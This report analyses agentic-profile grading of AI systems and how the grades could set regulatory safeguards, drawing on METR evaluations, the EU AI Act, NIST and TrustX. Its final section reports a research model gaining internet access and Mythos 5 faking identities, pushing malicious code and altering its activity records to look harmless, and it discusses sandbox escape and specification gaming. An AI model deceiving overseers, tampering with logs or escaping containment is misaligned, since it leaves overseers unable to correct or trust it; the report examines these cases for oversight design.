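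The original tasks are now nearly too easy to measure recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that those tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

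The word "reliably" is the main difficulty in grading an agent. The first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, in February, was 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. The 50% figure fell when METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. A grader who wants reliability would start from the one-hour figure, but the preprint has no rule for turning either figure into a grade. GPT-3.5 had a 50% horizon of 36 seconds, which leaves little time for the subgoals that GC.3 requires.

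Cut-offs would be hard to set in any case. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A grader would need the horizons themselves, however, and these are less robust. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

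It is also disputed whether these hours carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those extrapolations convert scores on a different index into METR's hours, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, a gap that large is a reason not to base a grade on hours alone.

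Other researchers have used task complexity to define autonomy itself. In a March 2026 study, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, split agents' recorded work into small meaningful steps and use the number of steps as a task's complexity, k. They avoid human completion time because it mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of whoever did it. If SR(k) is an agent's success rate at complexity k, and H is the success rate its user requires, then:

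Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

An agent's autonomy is measured by the most complex task it completes reliably. This merges two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions and loses information a regulator would want. The score comes from recorded benchmark runs, so it doesn't change if an owner later makes the agent stop for approval at every step.

The formula can also mislead a user. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time at level 3 and 85% at level 5. With H at 80%, its autonomy is 5, even though it falls short of 80% on the simpler level 3 tasks. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents struggle to find information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

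### A late-2026 model in two deployments

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can serve as the missing example of one model with and without tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel haven't graded it, so the grades below are this report's own, based on the preprint's scales, and other graders could reasonably disagree.

In the chat-only deployment, the model reads a user's messages and replies. In the other deployment, it has a shell (a command line for controlling a computer), a web browser and a payment account with a spending limit. Its owner sets its goal but doesn't approve individual steps.

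| Scale | Chat only | Shell, browser and payments | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.2: the user starts each exchange and decides what to do with the answer | A.4: finishes whole tasks alone, within the limits its owner sets | A.3 with tools, if the owner has to make critical decisions along the way |
| Efficacy | E.3: intermediate impact through people, who may adopt its code or plans wholesale | E.4: intermediate impact with nobody in between, some of it irreversible | E.2 in chat, the grade ChatGPT-3.5 got; E.3 with tools, if software actions count as mediated |
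| Goal complexity | GC.4: can plan and balance many subgoals in its reasoning | GC.4: can also carry the plan out and revise it on the way | GC.3 in chat, where it can't act on its plans |
| Generality | G.4: can work in most fields of human cognitive work | G.4: the same fields, with more ways to act in them | G.3, if success means a professional standard |

The efficacy grades depend heavily on the missing environment type. If payments and shell commands count as mediated, the model gets E.3 in both deployments, so access to a bank account doesn't change its grade. That result is hard to accept, which is the best reason to prefer E.4.

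The best evidence on goal complexity concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on one demanding test and on information from Anthropic, which also had a chance to edit the published summary. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

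GC.5 would require Mythos 5.2 to create its own goals without limit and to interpret vague ones. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had trouble interpreting vague goals. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities, but the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. It also chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. Mythos 5.2 may do better, but GC.4 is the safer grade.

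G.4 is the least certain of the grades. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. If operating "successfully" in a domain means meeting that kind of standard, G.4 is too high. There is also little evidence about many domains. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto the US labour market and found that only 1.4% of the examples concerned management and 0.3% concerned legal work.

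### Which profiles can be ranked

Autonomy alone puts AlphaGo level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at A.3, although one plays a board game and the other can operate a computer. The full profiles separate them. Dung's condition (no lower on any dimension, higher on at least one) ranks three of the six possible pairs:

| Pair | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Higher overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
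| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / AlphaGo | 3 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Waymo / AlphaGo | 4 / 3 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 1 | Waymo |
| AlphaGo / ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 3 | Neither |
| Waymo / ChatGPT-3.5 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 3 | Neither |
| Waymo / Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 3 | Neither |

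A single scale would have to order the remaining pairs, and that order would depend on how much each dimension counts. With equal weights, the grades add up to 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for Waymo. If generality counts double, Claude and Waymo tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18. Any positive weights give the same order for the three pairs that Dung's condition ranks. 凤凰网 concludes from the same four systems that no single axis can order agents as more or less agentic. That is right for the set as a whole, though half the pairs have a clear order.

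Most of the disagreement comes from generality, the dimension with the weakest basis in the seven definitions. Without it, Waymo would rank above both language models, and only AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 would remain unranked relative to each other. Changing a single grade can also change the ranking. If AlphaGo were graded A.4, as the SAE pattern suggests, it would no longer rank below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

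On the grades proposed above, Fable 5.2 with tools ranks above all four older systems. In chat only, it has more generality but less autonomy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model about two years older, so the two can't be ranked. The tool-equipped version's lead over Waymo also depends on treating payments and shell commands as physical actions. If they count as mediated, Waymo has higher efficacy and that pair can't be ranked either.

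## How a profile sets the safeguards an agent needs

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed agentic profiles to help regulators match safeguards to agents. In the 2025 preprint they start from two existing approaches. Under risk-proportionate regulation, rules get stricter as the expected risk of a system rises. Under sector regulation, cars, classrooms and customer service each have their own rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think both would work better if regulators knew which properties of an agent create the risk, so they give each dimension a separate job:

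| Dimension | What it decides | At low grades | At high grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How closely to monitor the agent | Periodic review (A.1) | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent (A.4) |
| Efficacy | Which safety requirements apply | Basic controls, if the agent can act only in a simulation | Comprehensive safety measures and an impact assessment (a study of the harm it could do), if it reaches the physical world |
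| Goal complexity | How to check that the agent pursues the right goal | Comparing outputs with instructions (GC.1) | Scalable oversight and interpretability |
| Generality | How widely the rules apply | One sector | Several sectors at once |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach specific safeguards to only three grades (A.1, A.4 and GC.1), so the owner of an A.3 agent has to guess at a level of oversight between periodic review and continuous monitoring.

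### What each dimension decides

An A.1 agent automates one task within narrow limits, so its owner can predict what it will do and check on it occasionally. An A.4 agent makes many decisions that nobody sees beforehand, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend monitoring it continuously.

Watching only helps if the person can react in time. The *Nature* version, as 凤凰网 reports it, gives the example of an agent that controls a power grid and misreads a voltage fluctuation. By the time its supervisor understands the first alarm, the agent may have rerouted power wrongly several times. The revised paper therefore calls for a complete log of the agent's actions, an emergency shutdown, and hard-coded conditions under which the agent stops automatically. It also calls for a check that the supervisor has enough time, information and authority to take over. This improves on the preprint, under whose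 wording a grid company could satisfy a regulator with an override button even if nobody could press it in time.

On efficacy, ifeng.com reports that developers of physical agents such as robots need stronger chains of accountability, which establish who is responsible for what the agent does. It adds that a risk assessment for low-efficacy agents in a simulation need only cover digital problems, such as contaminated data or an escape from the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agent runs.

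Goal complexity affects how people can check whether an agent is doing what its principal wants. For a program that summarises documents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest in the preprint comparing its summaries with human ones. That stops working when an agent makes long-term plans or trades one value against another, because people can't easily judge the result. For these agents, they recommend scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising work that people can't evaluate unaided, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's reasoning from its internal workings. According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* version also warns about specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. To trace such behaviour, it proposes continuous audits, a unique identifier for every action, and standard protocols for communication between agents.

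However, goal complexity is only a rough guide to how hard an agent's work is to check, because how quickly someone can judge the result matters at least as much as the number of subgoals. Driving is GC.4, but any bystander can see a car pass a school bus illegally. An agent that picks one of three cancer drugs has a single, direct goal, but it may take years to find out whether it picked well.

According to the preprint, specialised agents rarely cause trouble across several sectors, whereas general ones can carry a problem from one field to another or behave unexpectedly in uses nobody planned for. 凤凰网 reports that the *Nature* version recommends centralised, cross-sector governance for general agents and considers sector rules usually sufficient for the rest. The power-grid agent has low generality because it does one kind of work, but a blackout would hit hospitals, banks and railways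 together. The choice between sector rules and broader ones should therefore also depend on how far an agent's failures spread.

### Waymo and a tool-using model

Under the preprint's grades, Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools need different safeguards. Waymo is one grade higher on autonomy and efficacy, so it needs closer monitoring and a fuller assessment of the physical harm it could do. Claude, at A.3 for autonomy, still relies on its principal for critical decisions, so the natural safeguard is to require the principal's approval before a payment or deletion. Claude is also one grade higher on generality. A transport regulator could write most of the rules for a driverless taxi, but no single sector's regulator covers a model that both drafts contracts and edits medical records.

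The preprint recommends "continuous monitoring" for Waymo's grade but doesn't specify whether a person must do it. If a person must, Waymo falls short, because its remote staff don't watch the cars continuously. If software can do the monitoring, Waymo may well comply.

The contrast is weaker for a newer model. On the grades proposed earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 with a shell, a browser and a payment account matches Waymo on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and differs only in generality. Under the mapping, both therefore call for the same monitoring, safety requirements and verification. But an emergency stop for the car has to bring it safely to the kerb, while one for the model has to cancel pending payments, revoke its passwords and end any programs it has started. A regulator can see from the profile that both need a good emergency stop, but designing one requires details about the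 deployment that the four grades leave out.

### Existing rules and rival schemes

The EU AI Act starts from what people use a system for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and classifies uses such as sorting job applicants' CVs as high-risk. A CV-sorting program might only be A.1 and E.2, but it can keep someone from getting a job. An agent that pays a company's invoices could be A.4 and E.4 and probably isn't on the high-risk list. Each approach therefore identifies risks that the other misses.

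For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to override the system and to stop it "in a safe state", a useful condition when designing an emergency shutdown for a power grid. The article has no scale of autonomy, and supplying one is the easiest way profiles could be useful in existing law.

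There is still time to add one. The law firm Cooley notes that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management.

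The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission says in its guidance that the existing rules cover them, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it counts as posing systemic risk, a classification that gives its provider extra duties.

Regulators also have to decide how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. The choice matters because a checklist can miss failures like the one in Waymo's school-bus incident of January 2026. It would have recorded that the car could ask a person for help and that the person replied, but not that the reply was wrong, which emerged only in an actual case.

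The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best-known framework in the United States, is voluntary and has no fixed tiers, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel group it with the EU Act as a tiered system. It organises an institution's work into four functions, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) lists as Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. A profile could be part of the mapping, but the institution would still choose its own safeguards.

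NIST has since begun work specifically on agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports plans for industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity, which could eventually support the action identifiers in the *Nature* version. In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on "long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision". That description is close to high goal complexity and high autonomy, but it doesn't assign grades.

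Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, also want regulators to track dimensions: who has authority to decide, how independently the system runs, and who is accountable. They pay more attention than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to changes after deployment. Suppose a diagnostic program officially only advises doctors, but over time the doctors almost stop overriding it. The program now makes the decisions in practice, though its software hasn't changed. Its efficacy grade in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework could easily stay the same, because a doctor still acts on each output. Engin and Hand would have the hospital measure how often doctors override the program and tighten oversight when the rate falls too far.

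Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare such thresholds to those for body mass index, where height and weight vary continuously but doctors act at 25 and 30. They give no equivalent numbers for AI and acknowledge that measuring their dimensions is an unsolved problem. They would keep the EU's tiers to set minimum requirements and use the dimensions to adjust oversight from there.

### Thresholds and a rule for combining grades

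Liu and colleagues do supply thresholds in TrustX, their framework for organisations that build their own agents. The organisation scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius" (how many people a failure would affect), and assigns it one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. A score of 3 on any dimension, or the highest autonomy level, puts the agent in Tier 3, where controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension is normally Tier 1 and needs little beyond documentation, basic human supervision and audit logs. All other agents are Tier 2.

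Liu and colleagues also average the dimension scores and set a cut-off of 1.5 between the lower tiers, but the average never affects the result. It can only reach 1.5 if some dimension scores at least 2, which already rules out Tier 1.

Their example scores put physical agents, such as Waymo's cars, in Tier 3 for autonomy, authority to act, blast radius and irreversibility. Tool-using agents are in Tier 3 for different reasons: they reach outside systems and have many paths by which data can leak. A separate checklist can add controls for particular risks, but the tier itself doesn't show how the two kinds of agent differ. A profile does, which is a good reason to prefer one when choosing safeguards. The tier is more useful for deciding quickly whether an agent needs a board's approval.

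People can still disagree about numerical scores. Liu and colleagues give agents that execute payments a 1 for authority to act, although in their rubric a 1 means read-only or advisory and a 3 means full authority to execute transactions. Correcting that one score would move payment agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues admit that scoring is subjective.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales are further from regulatory use. In the preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating measures remains a major task. They set no grade at which a safeguard becomes compulsory and give no general rule for combining grades. Basing monitoring on autonomy alone wouldn't work, because a Go program graded A.4, as the SAE pattern suggests for AlphaGo, would need continuous monitoring and an override. Using the highest grade, as TrustX does, wouldn't work either, because AlphaGo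 and ChatGPT-3.5 both have 3 as their highest grade and would be treated alike.

A better rule would let efficacy limit how much the other grades add to the safeguards required, since an agent that can't change anything important needs little supervision however independent it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already make contained efficacy a condition for accepting A.5, and they could extend the same reasoning to lower autonomy grades.

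The *Nature* version also leaves open who would assign the grades, according to 凤凰网. If developers graded their own agents, they could keep a token approval step to justify a grade of A.3 and avoid the monitoring that comes with A.4.

### Blame and legal responsibility

Another open question in the *Nature* version, according to 凤凰网, is how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, the firms that build an agent into other products, and the owners of platforms. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied how ordinary people divide it in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They wrote a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. Three groups of just over 50 people each read a different version, then rated both parties from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings, with the AI first:

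| AI agency | What happens | Causal rating (AI / human) | Blame (AI / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 |
| Medium | The user asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 |
| High | The AI decides to seek influence and hacks accounts to pay for it | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 |

Responsibility shifted to the AI once it chose the means. Letting it also choose the goal made no significant difference to the causal ratings.

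However, the user's request also changes, from ordering a crime in the low version to something innocent in the medium version, which may explain part of the fall in ratings of the user. In a separate study using the medium version, participants' written explanations mentioned intent and foreseeability (26%) more often than autonomy (20%).

Carro and Lagnado's high-autonomy version probably also raises goal complexity on the preprint's scale, although they claim to have varied only autonomy. GC.5 includes open-ended creation of goals, and an AI that seeks money for the sake of influence has at least one goal nested inside another. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of autonomy and goal complexity.

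The study is good evidence about whom people blame after a harmful act, which could matter to courts that rely on common sense about causes, but it can't show which safeguards would have prevented the act. Participants blamed the medium and high versions of the AI almost equally, yet the two need different precautions. A ban on illegal methods might be enough for an AI that is only looking for a way to make money, but an AI that has decided to seek influence could look for another way to get it.

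In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less causal than before, but the AI's rating didn't fall. This complicates a chain of accountability, because an AI system has no money of its own to compensate the victims.

The grades of such a system don't determine whether it could ever be legally responsible. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, argues that profiles measure how much agency a system has but not what type it is. Fourie's typology distinguishes legal from moral agency, individual from collective, and human from non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation, for example, is a collective, legal, non-human agent. It can sign contracts and be sued, whether or not it is also a moral agent. The two combinations that Fourie calls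 controversial are an AI system as an individual legal agent and an AI system as an individual moral agent. A grade of A.4 doesn't place a system in either category, so a court would still need legal grounds for holding its developer or owner liable.

### Aims and containment

Two agents can have identical profiles and behave very differently, because the grades measure power and independence but don't measure whether an agent's aims are good. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices correctly gets the same four grades as a copy that somebody has altered to send small sums to a private account.

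A profile can help a regulator decide how closely to examine an agent, but it can't show what the examination will find. The preprint already uses goal complexity this way, with deeper checks for higher grades. The results of those checks should also affect the safeguards, because an agent that fails a test of its aims needs tighter control than one with the same profile that passes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's exception for A.5 requires robust alignment, which no combination of grades can establish, so regulators should record test results next to the profile.

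The preprint's basic controls for simulated environments work only if the agent stays contained. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention in a footnote that safety researchers worry capable agents might escape. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Human oversight can fail too. Fourie recounts a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, then unreleased, created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A mediated environment is safer than a physical one only if the person in the middle can refuse, and a deceived person can't judge when to refuse. The incident also suggests that logs of an agent's actions should be protected from the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA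 recommend securing the monitoring systems. After an incident, they recommend verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work.

A defender of profiles can answer that the other grades help predict whether containment will hold. AlphaGo can only output moves, so it has no obvious way out of its game. A model with high goal complexity and generality might find a way out if it ran on the same computer. A regulator could therefore record two efficacy grades for an agent, one with its barriers intact and one if they failed. AlphaGo would be E.1 on both, while a coding agent might be E.1 inside its sandbox and E.4 outside. Until tests show that the sandbox holds, the second grade should determine the controls. This would burden some experiments that turn out to be harmless, so it makes most sense for agents with high goal complexity and generality.
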